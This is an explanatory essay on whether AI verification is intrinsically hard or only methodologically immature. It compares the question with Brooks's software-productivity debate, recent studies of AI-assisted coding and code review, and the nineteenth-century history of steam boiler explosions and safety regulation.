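# Whether AI systems are inherently hard to verify or the methods are immature

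## The question and the terms it needs

An engineer who designs a bridge can explain why it will hold. She knows the loads, the strength of the steel and the ways steel fails, so she can calculate how much more weight the deck could take before a girder gave way. Developers of large neural networks, the kind of program behind chatbots and driverless cars, can report that a network gave acceptable answers to thousands of test questions, but they can usually say much less about why it did so or whether it will do so on the next question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, compares AI with mature safety-critical industries, where systems often have to meet measurable reliability thresholds. It concludes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour.

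Some people think AI systems are inherently hard to verify, much as the software engineer Fred Brooks argued in 1986 that part of the difficulty of writing software is inherent in software. Others think verification methods are immature and will catch up, as they did for earlier machines. If they will, a regulator can fund them and wait; otherwise, someone has to build different systems or accept weaker assurances. Timing also matters, because a method that arrives thirty years late doesn't help the people who relied on the system in the meantime.

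### Specifying, checking and certifying

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, which someone can check the system against. For an autopilot, one line might require the aircraft to stay within a stated range of the chosen altitude while in altitude-hold mode. This example comes from *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) by Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in critical systems. They would call that line a requirement and use "specification" only for the description of how the autopilot is to achieve it. The wider use of the word covers both.

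*Verification* means establishing that a system meets its specification. Engineers distinguish it from validation, which means checking whether a system that met the specification would be safe. A verified system can still kill people if its specification is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. The failures that did occur came from requirements that missed or mishandled a hazard, as in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, where the designers had not dealt with a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor.

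The strictest kind is *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification. For example, a proof about a railway junction's control logic can cover every possible sequence of train movements, including ones nobody has tried, and establish that the logic never clears two trains onto the same stretch of track. But if the proof is about a model that leaves out broken signal lamps, it doesn't cover what happens when a lamp breaks.

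*Testing* means running the system on chosen or sampled inputs and judging what it does. An engineer might feed ten thousand street photographs to a car's vision software and count the pedestrians it misses. The count covers only those photographs, so any claim about how the software will perform on the road also needs an argument that the photographs resemble what the car will encounter.

*Certification* is a formal decision by a recognised body that the evidence for a system's safety is sufficient for a stated use. The stated use is essential. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies airplanes, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because the hazards lie in the surroundings where the software operates. This makes it hard to certify general-purpose AI models, which their developers intend as parts for a wide range of applications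 that other people will build later.

The certifying body often reads a *safety case*. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. Safety cases were developed in response to disasters. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. The operator of an oil platform might argue that the crew can reach the lifeboats whichever single module is on fire, and support each step with drawings, fire trials and timed drills. Proofs and test results go into a safety case as evidence, but neither is a safety case on its own, because someone still has to argue from them that the system is safe.

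### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

In an ordinary program, programmers write the rules in code. One line might raise an aircraft's nose when its altitude falls below a certain figure, and other people can read that line and object to it. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by "weights", adds up the products, and passes on a result. Before training, the weights are arbitrary and the outputs useless. Developers then feed in an example, such as a photograph labelled "stop sign", and compare the network's output with the label. For every weight, an algorithm works out whether a slight increase would make the error larger or smaller, then moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error (new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error). After many repetitions, the network recognises stop signs. The same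 code can train a network to recognise stop signs or tumours. The trained networks differ in their weights, of which a general-purpose model has billions or trillions, and no line of code contains the rule the network uses to identify a stop sign.

The learned rule may therefore differ from the intended one without anybody noticing. IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* gives a hypothetical example in which engineers teach a car to avoid pedestrians by having people in orange safety shirts stand around. A network could do very well in that training by learning to avoid orange shirts. Inspecting the network would not show which rule it had learned because, as the safety researcher Philip Koopman explains in the article, it contains only statistical numbers. Rodvold had already written in 1999, in a passage that MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical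 Systems* reprints, that inspecting a network's weights generally gives developers little idea why it produces a given result.

Conventional verification depends largely on understanding how the implementation works in every circumstance, and Bloomfield and Rushby judge that this is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly notes that engineers may be unable to trace a behaviour that matters for safety from the intended function to any design document.

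### What an "intrinsic limit" could be

An *intrinsic limit* on verification comes from the system itself and remains however good the methods become. A *methodological limit* comes from the present state of tools, data or practice, and would disappear if these improved. However, people who call a limit intrinsic can mean quite different things.

People who call AI systems inherently hard to verify may mean that no method could succeed, whatever resources it had. Computer science has theorems that prove this for certain questions about programs. Such a limit is permanent, but it applies only to the exact question in the theorem, which may not be the question a regulator is asking.

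Or they may mean that methods exist but the computation they need grows too fast with the size of the system. Suppose the work of a check doubles with every component. Thirty components take about a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds, but three hundred take about 10⁹⁰, which no conceivable computer could finish. Proofs about neural networks seem to face a similar problem. Researchers have proved exact safety properties of a network for an airborne collision-avoidance system, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which discusses how regulators might certify AI, says such methods are infeasible for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. This sense of "inherently hard" is weaker than it sounds, because the growth may hold only for the worst case and for the known methods. A better method, or a system that is easier to check than the worst case, could avoid it.

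In the loosest sense of an intrinsic limit, the methods improve, but more slowly than the systems change. If tools double the size of network they can handle every two years, and developers build networks ten times larger in the same period, the gap widens fivefold even if no theorem limits the tools. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in testing, where fixed sets of test questions are built rapidly in the expectation that they will be much less useful, or obsolete, within a few months. By the strict definition this isn't an intrinsic limit, because the methods could catch up if the systems stopped changing for a while, but anyone who has to approve a system this year still faces the gap.

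The difficulty may also lie in the strength of the claim being verified, rather than in the system or the method. *Position* (2026), a position paper on AI governance, argues that observing a model's behaviour is often adequate for verifying claims about narrow limits on capability, demographic bias or robustness to specified disturbances. According to the paper, the same evidence cannot establish claims about a model's internal representations or about what an autonomous system will do over long stretches of work, but governance now demands claims that strong. Demanding weaker claims would close the gap with the same model and the same tests, though whether to do so is a separate question.

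### Locating the difficulty

Past technologies are useful here because some of their difficulties went away, and one can look at what removed them.

- If better tools removed the difficulty while the system stayed the same, the limit was in the method.
- If only a redesign removed it, the limit was in the artefact, the thing people had built.
- If only a weaker claim removed it, the limit was in the demand.

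*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) gives the toy example of a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up each answer in a huge stored table. Nobody knows where the table came from. The program passes 120 tests. In Worden's view, this shows only that those 120 entries are correct, because there is no rule behind the table from which to infer the rest.

Suppose the table covers numbers of up to three digits. It then has a million entries, and an ordinary computer can compare them all with the output of a trusted multiplier almost instantly. This removes the doubt without changing the table, so the limit was in the method, which used too few spot checks (120).

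If the table covers numbers of up to ten digits, it has 10²⁰ entries, and checking them all at a billion comparisons a second takes more than three thousand years. Each further digit multiplies the work by a hundred, so faster machines don't help for long. A better solution is to redesign the system by replacing the table with a program for long multiplication. That procedure is short enough for a person to prove correct for every pair of whole numbers, and a modest number of tests will then catch slips in the programming. The buyer may also need only a weaker claim, such as that fewer than one answer in a thousand will be wrong on the pairs she will actually use. About 3,000 trials without an error, on pairs drawn at random from those, support that claim with 95% confidence.

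The word "only" in the test therefore matters. For the ten-digit table, a redesign and a weaker claim both succeed, so the conclusion is that this artefact does not suit this demand. In a historical case, one then has to look at which of the two people gave up.

A limit can lie in the artefact itself and still result from a design choice, as the multiplier's did, since it didn't have to use a table. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a driverless shuttle bus. If the bus shares its route with cars and pedestrians, it needs a learned vision system that nobody knows how to assure. On a dedicated track or rails it can do without one, but it can go only where the track goes. For some tasks the choice is less free than it was for the multiplier. Long multiplication could replace the table, but nobody has a comparable written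 rule for spotting a pedestrian in a photograph.

Worden thinks that a large network is like the table in that the only complete theory of it is the list of its weights, and the only way to use that theory is to run the network. On this view, no tool will ever help. This follows if the weights are as patternless as the table, which is patternless by stipulation. Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out whether they contain regularities that can be stated more briefly than the full list of weights. The proofs about the small collision-avoidance network are already evidence against the idea that one can never prove anything general about a learned system.

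The test works only in retrospect, once a difficulty has gone away, and this weakness matters for AI in particular. When a difficulty persists, as most of those with large networks do, even decades of failure could reflect either an intrinsic limit or a method that nobody has found yet. The test also handles the pace of AI development poorly, because tools may eventually be able to verify each system but arrive too late every time.

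### The main camps

Worden is among those who consider the limit intrinsic, and he says that neither future engineers nor a superintelligent AI would overcome it. Weidinger and colleagues are among those who blame immature methods. They argue that people can trust bridges and medicines because these are rigorously assessed, and that AI evaluation has to become a similar science, with better measurements and institutions to run them. Researchers in interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal computations, hold that tests of behaviour cannot identify the mechanism behind a good result, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues, and that one therefore has to examine the mechanism itself. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum between two perspectives. At the dependability end, engineers do not expect to understand learned components adequately,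 so they surround them with simpler "guards", conventional where possible, that check what the components do. At the trustworthiness end, they seek assurance in the learned components themselves. *Position* argues that there is a mismatch between the claims that governance demands and the evidence that present methods can supply.

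## Software productivity and the claim that some difficulty is inherent

By the mid-1980s, computer hardware had been getting rapidly cheaper for thirty years. Software projects still ran late and over budget, and their managers hoped for an invention that would reduce software costs as quickly. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) told them not to expect one. Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, had managed the development of OS/360, IBM's huge and very late operating system, in the 1960s.

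"No Silver Bullet" claims that no single development, in technology or management, promises by itself a tenfold improvement within a decade in productivity, reliability or simplicity. This leaves room for a fivefold gain from one invention, or a tenfold gain from several together. Brooks expected such a combined tenfold gain, provided people made a disciplined effort to develop and spread the inventions already under way. "There is no royal road, but there is a road," he wrote. People often cite the paper as saying that software can't get much better, but Brooks was making a claim about the pace of improvement.

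A tenfold gain in a decade is about 26% a year. Hardware's performance for the price had grown a millionfold over thirty years, or 58% a year. Brooks called this the anomaly, since no other technology had ever improved so fast, and attributed it to a shift from assembling computers out of parts to producing them by an industrial process. Software looked slow only by comparison. AI verification may likewise be progressing at a normal speed for an engineering discipline, and people may complain that it lags only because AI models are improving unusually fast.

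### Essence and accident

Brooks borrowed two terms from Aristotle. Essential difficulty is inherent in the software itself, while accidental (meaning "incidental") difficulty comes only with the way people produce software today. In a payroll program, for example, someone has to decide what happens to the holiday pay of an employee who goes part-time in the middle of a month. This difficulty is essential because people have to make the decision whatever programming language they use. Writing the decision as machine instructions that fit into 64 kilobytes of memory is an accidental difficulty because a better language and a bigger computer remove that work.

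"No Silver Bullet" by Fred Brooks attributes the great past gains in software productivity to removing accidental difficulties. High-level languages raised productivity at least fivefold by letting programmers write something close to algebra while a translating program produced the machine instructions. Time-sharing gave programmers quick answers, so they no longer lost their train of thought while waiting for a job to run. But each of these gains had a ceiling. Once a computer responds within about a tenth of a second, people stop noticing the delay, so a faster response brings no further benefit.

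What remained was the essence, and Brooks named four properties that make it hard: complexity, conformity, changeability and invisibility.

Brooks argues that software is complex because it has no repeated parts. An office block can have hundreds of identical windows, but programmers who notice two similar parts merge them into one subroutine that the rest of the program can call. A bigger program therefore has more distinct parts, and because they interact, its complexity grows much faster than its size. Physicists cope with complexity by studying simplified models, which works when the details they leave out don't matter. A simplified model of a program often leaves out details that are essential to what the program does.

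Conformity means that software has to fit arbitrary rules that other people made, such as tax law or a particular bank's file format. A programmer can't derive these rules from an underlying principle or simplify them by redesigning the software alone.

Software is also under constant pressure to change. Users who like a program try it for purposes its designers never had in mind, and a successful program outlives the machine it first ran on. Buildings change as well, but everyone understands what it costs to move a wall, which discourages people from making changes.

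Finally, software is invisible. An architect's floor plan lets a client see that a room is missing. A program has no shape in space, so any drawing of it shows only one set of relations, such as the order in which the steps run or the flow of data between them.

### The nine-tenths arithmetic

Suppose a share *a* of the effort on a project is accidental, and a new tool removes all of it. That leaves 1 − *a* of the effort, so the same team can do 1/(1 − *a*) times as much work.

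- If half the effort is accidental, the gain is 1/0.5, or twofold.
- If 90% is accidental, the gain is 1/0.1, or tenfold.

If less than 90% of the effort is accidental, even a tool that eliminates all of it can't make a team ten times more productive. If exactly 90% is accidental and a tool makes that part ten times faster, the work still takes 10% + 9% = 19% of the original time, a gain of only about 5.3 times.

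Brooks doubted that accidental difficulties still took up anything like nine tenths of a programmer's time. He thought conceptual work already took most of it. His argument depends heavily on this claim, which he offers as a belief rather than a measurement.

The arithmetic also depends on the essential hours being fixed, and Brooks gave reasons why they might not be. Quick prototypes help clients find out what they want, which is essential work. A firm can also avoid the work by buying an existing program. Brooks pointed out that *n* copies of a program in use effectively multiply its developers' productivity by *n*, so if a hundred firms buy one payroll program instead of each writing their own, the gain is a hundredfold. He called this mass market the most profound long-run trend in software engineering, and it isn't obvious why it shouldn't count as a silver bullet.

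### What he said about proofs

Formal verification was one of the possible silver bullets that Brooks examined. He thought it was a very powerful idea and expected it to be important for software such as secure operating-system kernels, which engineers have since verified. But he did not think it would save labour, because it took so much work that people had verified only a few substantial programs. Proofs can also contain mistakes, so testing would have to continue.

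His more serious objection was that even a perfect proof establishes only that a program meets its specification. Arriving at a complete and consistent specification is the hardest part of the job, and much of the work of building a program is finding mistakes in the specification. He also said that clients cannot specify a modern program completely and correctly before trying some versions of it.

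The labour of proving is a methodological limit, since a better automatic prover would reduce it. However good the prover, a client would still have to work out what she wants the software to do. That is harder for a driverless car's pedestrian detector than for payroll software, because a payroll clerk can at least describe the rules she follows.

### Cox, Harel and the second look in 1995

Brad Cox, who created the programming language Objective-C, replied in the magazine BYTE with *There Is a Silver Bullet* (1990). There and in later writings, he argued that software could go through an industrial revolution. In his view, the parts of a program are all different because programmers build everything from first principles, a practice he complained about in *What if there's a Silver Bullet... And the Competition Gets it First?* As a result, anyone who opens a program finds components that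 nobody has seen before. In *Software's Chronic Crisis*, a 1994 Scientific American article, he compared programming with musket making before Eli Whitney, the manufacturer whom Americans associate with interchangeable parts. He proposed a market in ready-made software components. In a preface to *No Silver Bullet*, he predicted that such markets would put software on the same price-performance curve as tangible goods.

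If Cox is right, much of the complexity is accidental, and organising the trade differently would remove it. He also complained that the 1986 paper left markets out of its list of solutions. This is hardly fair, since the paper has a whole section on buying software instead of building it and mentions an earlier proposal for a marketplace in modules. The real disagreement is over how much such a market would achieve. Programmers today assemble much of their software from ready-made libraries, many of them free, but they still have to decide what the finished product should do.

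Harel, a computer scientist at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, answered both Brooks and a similarly discouraging 1985 paper by David Parnas on software for missile defence in *Biting the silver bullet* (1992). He accepted most of their specific points but thought both had overlooked developments that were too recent or too immature when they wrote. He also asked readers to imagine the same "no silver bullet" paper appearing in 1952. It would have been plainly wrong, since high-level languages and time-sharing were still to come, and Harel took this as a reason to distrust the division into essence and accident.

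Brooks defended his argument in *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, nine years into the decade it covered. He answered Harel that nobody could have made the same claim in 1952, when accidental difficulties clearly dominated programming. He agreed with Cox that reusable components were a good way to address the essential difficulty, but insisted that this difficulty lies in the functions people want from software, however it is built.

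The argument in this exchange depends on the size of the accidental share. That share was above nine tenths in the 1950s, if Brooks is right about that decade, and below nine tenths by 1986. Anyone applying the argument to another field, such as AI verification, would have to estimate the share there, because the distinction between essential and accidental difficulty doesn't determine how much of each there is.

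Daniel Berry of the University of Waterloo later defended the claim that some difficulty is inherent, in a paper for a 2002 workshop. He examined a range of programming methods and tools and found that each has a step so painful that programmers avoid or postpone it. The pain generally comes where the method has to deal with the requirements, which keep changing. The workshop's call for papers had said there was no proof that the object-oriented methods of the previous decade had raised productivity.

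### AI-written code

Brooks also rejected artificial intelligence as a silver bullet. The hard thing about building software, he wrote, is "deciding what to say, not saying it", so a tool that helps with the saying can bring only marginal gains. In 1986 he was thinking of speech recognition and of expert systems, which apply rules collected from human experts. Language models have since made the saying extremely easy, and two studies from 2026 measure what followed.

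He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that a developer submits for review, and merging it makes it part of the program. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

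AI doesn't account for all of that. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output, adjusted for company-wide changes in each month, and estimated that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. They are more confident of the direction of the effect than of its size. They also consider the company unusually favourable because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new code repositories. In repositories from before 2022, the gain on adopting AI was about 12% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. These figures do not measure the value of the additional code.

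Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at what reaches users. In a sample of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, they compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who use autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone.

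| Output per developer | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues report that coding activity, which they measure in commits, rises by 180% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, they found more new apps since mid-2025, but no increase in how much people used new apps in the apps' first three months.

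They attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each later stage, such as reviewing and releasing. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between incoming code and human effort, σ, is 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, and above one, plentiful code could largely make up for scarce reviewers. When σ is below one, even an unlimited supply of code can multiply the next stage's output by at most (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)), where θ is the percentage rise in that stage's output for a 1% rise in incoming code. With σ = 0.25 the exponent is −1/3, so at θ = 0.9 the ceiling is about 2.2. The formula resembles the 1/(1 − *a*) of the nine-tenths arithmetic, but θ is not a share of effort. The formula also holds human effort at the next stage fixed, whereas real developers could move the hours they save to reviewing.

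Both studies fit what Brooks predicted. If developers' hours had stayed the same, a factor of 2.09 would mean the effort per pull request had fallen by 52%. The more careful estimate of 1.46 corresponds to 32%, and the 1.3 for releases to 23%. All three reductions are far below nine tenths, even though tools had increased the number of lines of code about seventeenfold.

But they don't settle whether he was right. A tenfold gain in a decade requires a factor of only about 2.5 in four years, which is roughly how long these tools have existed. Releases are far behind that pace, but pull requests at the one company are ahead of it, having doubled in little more than a year. Neither study measures reliability or simplicity directly.

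The remaining human work may not be essential either. Brooks counted testing the design as essential but checking that the code faithfully expresses the design as accidental, and a reviewer does both. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article by Brian Eastwood for MIT Sloan, Demirer describes some bottlenecks as technical and mechanical tasks that AI happens to be bad at. The article also suggests using AI to reduce the bureaucracy around approvals. Tools that did these things well would increase the number of releases even if the essential work stayed the same.

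The figures may also soon be out of date. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain among early users of Claude Code, a coding agent, rose sharply when a better model came out, and they attribute the increase mainly to the models. A study by He and colleagues found that gains grew as each developer accumulated experience, but it could not separate this effect from that of new models. If the models are responsible, the ceiling in spring 2026 is a poor guide to the ceiling in 2028.

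For verification, the figures on code review matter more than those on output. In about a year, the number of pull requests at the company rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so nearly a third went in without human review. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger proportion of changes, which is mildly reassuring, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects.

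### A model of the rate of improvement

Brooks gave reasons for expecting slow progress but no way to calculate how slow. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009) derive a rate of progress for technologies in general from a very simple model. A technology consists of *n* components, each with a cost. Changing one component also changes others, so each change affects *d* components in total. An imaginary inventor repeatedly picks a component at random, draws new random costs for all *d* affected components, and keeps the change only if their combined cost falls.

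If *d* = 1 and costs lie between 0 and 1, a random new cost is lower than the current cost *c* with probability *c*. Success therefore gets rarer as the technology improves, and at a cost of 0.1, only one attempt in ten succeeds. If *d* = 3, three random costs have to be low together, and the chance of this is proportional to the cube of the current cost. Cutting the cost tenfold makes the next success a thousand times rarer.

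After many attempts, the cost follows the formula

cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γ*d*)),

where γ stands for the difficulty of finding a better version of a single component. Set γ to 1, and the exponent is −1/*d*. A tenfold cut in cost then takes 10^*d* times as many attempts, which is 10 times as many at *d* = 1 and 1,000 times as many at *d* = 3 (the cube root of 1,000 is 10). If the running total of attempts doubles every year, the tenfold cut takes 3.3 years at *d* = 1 and ten years at *d* = 3. At *d* = 3, each doubling of attempts brings the cost down to about 80% of what it was, which McNerney and colleagues note is a common figure for real industries.

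The exponent doesn't depend on the total number of components, *n*. A larger *n* delays the start of rapid improvement, but afterwards a technology with a million parts improves at the same rate as one with a thousand, as long as each part affects equally few others. So size alone would not make software slow to improve, and the claim about complexity has to rest on how the parts interact. Brooks mentions that programmers try to limit these interactions by cutting links between parts of a program until its structure becomes a hierarchy. In the model, this would permanently speed up improvement.

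When some components have more connections than others, the slowest-improving component eventually determines the rate for the whole technology. McNerney and colleagues find that if there is only one such bottleneck, progress comes in rare, large jumps separated by long periods of very little improvement. An engineer in one of these periods would see the same thing as an engineer who had reached a permanent limit.

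The model assumes an inventor who searches blindly and never changes the pattern of connections. Real engineers have knowledge and can redesign things, and McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer should do better. There is also no good way to measure γ separately. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that models of this family ignore the exchange between science and technology, which can help an engineer decide where to look. Applying the formula to verification tools would require treating their shortcomings as costs that add up across their parts, which seems a stretch. The model is better for explaining how progress can be steady in one field and very slow in another, even when no theorem rules out faster progress.

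### The four properties in a trained network

Brooks was writing about programs whose conceptual structure people had designed. A neural network learns its structure in training, so the four properties he considered inherent to software may not apply to it.

Brooks's claim about complexity applies to a neural network's learned weights but not to the rest of it. The network's units all perform the same kind of sum, and developers can enlarge it by adding more of them. Brooks said this was possible with hardware but not with software. The weights, however, all differ and interact nonlinearly, so simplifying them may lose what matters unless researchers find regularities in them. The improvement model doesn't imply that such a dense system must improve slowly, because training follows the slope of the error rather than searching blindly.

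Conformity is still a source of difficulty, but the difficulty has shifted from building the system to checking it. A driverless car has to obey the signs and customs of the country it drives in, which are as arbitrary as any file format. Developers don't have to write all of them down, because the network can learn many of them from examples. But to write a specification, the people who check the car have to state conventions that the developers could leave unstated.

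General-purpose models face at least as much pressure to change as ordinary software, since people keep finding new uses for them, but small changes are harder to make safely. A programmer can edit one rule and trace which other parts of the program depend on it, but a developer who retrains a network to correct one behaviour may shift many weights at once and then has to test for what else has changed. Old test results may no longer apply. However, a developer can freeze the weights and release the next version as a separate product, and in that respect a model is more like a car than like the frequently patched programs of 1986.

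Invisibility applies to neural networks in the sense that there is no helpful picture of one. A diagram of a network's layers shows how numbers pass through it but not what it has learned. However, anyone who has the network can read every weight and record every intermediate result while it runs.

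## Steam boilers and the science that came after them

Brooks expected some of the difficulty of software to remain no matter what tools people invented. Steam boilers are the strongest historical case for expecting the opposite. Engineers built high-pressure boilers for decades without understanding why some burst, and later engineers learned to build boilers that almost never do.

James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch (psi). Higher pressure would have made them more powerful and economical, but Watt opposed it because of the danger of explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built high-pressure engines. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1992) recounts that they soon knew a great deal about engines but very little about boilers, including how pressure builds up inside them and how corrosion weakens them. They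 added safety valves, and lead plugs intended to melt when a boiler overheated, but the number of explosions kept rising.

### Explosions on the rivers

The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people and injured 2,097. These totals are a poor measure of risk because traffic was growing fast. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) therefore divides explosions and deaths on the western rivers (the Mississippi and its tributaries) by the miles that passengers and crew travelled. The table averages the paper's yearly rates over four periods, with breaks at the federal safety laws of 1838 and 1852.

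| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 44 | 238 |
| 1830–38 | 29 | 313 |
| 1839–52 | 9 | 88 |
| 1853–60 | 2.3 | 28 |

The explosion rate had fallen by about four fifths before the second law took effect. The same data imply that the number of explosions rose from four in 1825 to sixteen in 1850, because people were travelling 32 times as far. Newspaper readers would therefore have thought that travel was becoming more dangerous. Langlois and colleagues use the rates to criticise the historian John Burke, who in 1966 described an unregulated industry that failed until the government stepped in.

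### Bursting boilers on purpose

In February 1830 a boiler on the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. The Treasury Secretary then gave about $1,500 to the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, this was the first time the federal government had paid for private research.

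The experimenters built a small glass boiler with brass ends and a larger iron one, a foot across and three feet long, inside a brick furnace, to test the theories of the day. When they added water to an overheated boiler, the pressure fell, and the more they added, the further it fell. One respected engineer had held that the added water would turn to steam so violently that the boiler would burst. They also showed that the water didn't break down into hydrogen and oxygen, which ruled out the theory that exploding hydrogen was the cause. Finally, they took boilers to an abandoned quarry and blew them up by raising the pressure gradually, although steamboat men believed that only a sudden rise could cause an explosion.

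They also found a fault in a safety device that French law required, a plug made of an alloy that melted at a set temperature. Steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy and make the plug less reliable. Alexander Dallas Bache, who supervised the work, suggested enclosing the alloy in a metal tube. Meanwhile, a second group under the chemist Walter Johnson built a machine to measure how heat affected the strength of iron, steel and copper.

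The institute delivered its reports in 1836 and 1837, but for more than a decade few of the people running boilers on the rivers knew about them. Langlois and colleagues report that the institute printed only 500 copies of its study, apart from the instalments in its own journal. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in an edition of 10,000.

### What brought the rate down

Much of the early improvement came from craftsmen who made small changes without much theory. By the end of the 1830s, western steamboats shared one basic engine design, so builders could refine it. They replaced cast iron with wrought iron in the ends of boilers. They also adopted the "doctor pump", which kept feeding water to the boiler while the boat stood still. Most explosions happened at or near docks. Older pumps ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat stopped, but the fire kept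 burning, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Boatmen knew that low water and explosions went together, although they had the wrong explanation.

The law of 1838 did very little. Congress passed it after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people. It required inspections but set no criteria for them, and inspectors lived on five-dollar fees from boat owners. Langlois and colleagues fitted a trend to the yearly rates and looked for a sudden drop after the law, but found no significant effect.

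The law of 1852 created a federal inspection service and required an annual pressure test. An inspector filled the boiler with cold water and pumped in more until the pressure reached one and a half times the working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split without exploding. For a thin-walled cylinder,

stress in the wall = pressure × radius / wall thickness.

A typical western boiler was 42 inches across and had walls a quarter of an inch thick. At 110 psi, the highest working pressure the law allowed, the stress in the walls was 110 × 21 / 0.25, or about 9,200 psi. The test raised it to about 13,900 psi. Sound wrought iron could bear roughly 50,000 psi, so a boiler that failed the test had a serious flaw, such as a bad joint or heavily corroded plate.

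The economists' estimates imply that the explosion rate after 1852 was about 65% lower than it would otherwise have been, and the death rate about 83% lower. Some of the reduction may be due to the doctor pump and other devices that came into wide use just before the law, and the estimates rest on only 36 years of data. Still, the economists found no comparable drop when they moved the supposed date of the law to 1848 or 1850.

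They also projected the earlier trend forward. The projection gave 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860, but the actual figure was 2.2 in both years. At the same rate of decline, the projection would have reached 2.2 in about 1864. By this estimate, the improvement would have come without the law, but about a decade later.

Liability seems to have mattered less. The 1838 law treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could show otherwise, but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not afford damages. Congress dropped this provision in 1852, and the number of explosions still fell.

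The effect of the Franklin Institute's research is harder to measure. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. Their statistics don't test this, and they found no significant drop starting in 1850, the year after the institute's findings finally circulated widely. But knowledge may spread too gradually to produce a sudden drop, and the research did influence Congress.

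The 1852 law covered only steamboats. Factory boilers depended more on insurers, who had to pay when a boiler burst and so had a reason to inspect it first. Insurers also saw far more failures than any single factory owner did. In 1872, Marten, the chief engineer of a British inspection and insurance company, published abstracts of such failures in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*. In the United States, an insurer's inspectors set high standards for construction, according to Design World.

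Britain began to enforce high standards for boilers late in the nineteenth century. Leveson reports that boiler explosions killed 14 people there in 1905 and 383 in the United States. The United States had roughly twice as many people, but that explains only a small part of the difference. A proper comparison would also need the number of boilers in each country.

American factories were meanwhile using more boilers at higher pressures. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), gives a typical pressure of 30 psi in 1850 and 80 psi in 1890. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the 1880s. The country had about 100,000 boilers by the end of that decade, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year. In March 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. State boiler rules followed in 1908, and in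 1915 ASME published its first boiler code, a book of 114 pages. Invention & Technology calls it the first comprehensive standard for designing, building, inspecting and testing boilers, and says it contributed significantly to public safety.

Boiler explosions became rare during the twentieth century. It is hard to say how much the code contributed, because better steel and insurers' inspections also made boilers safer. In states that adopted the code, it did let factory owners buy boilers whose designs others had already tried, so they benefited from the lessons of earlier explosions even if they had never heard of them.

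### Leveson's comparison with software

Nancy Leveson, then a computer scientist at the University of Washington, compared this history with the software of her own time in a paper that IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted in 2021. She thought software engineering lagged behind computer hardware, as boilers had lagged behind engines, and that engineers were again adding safety features without understanding why accidents happened.

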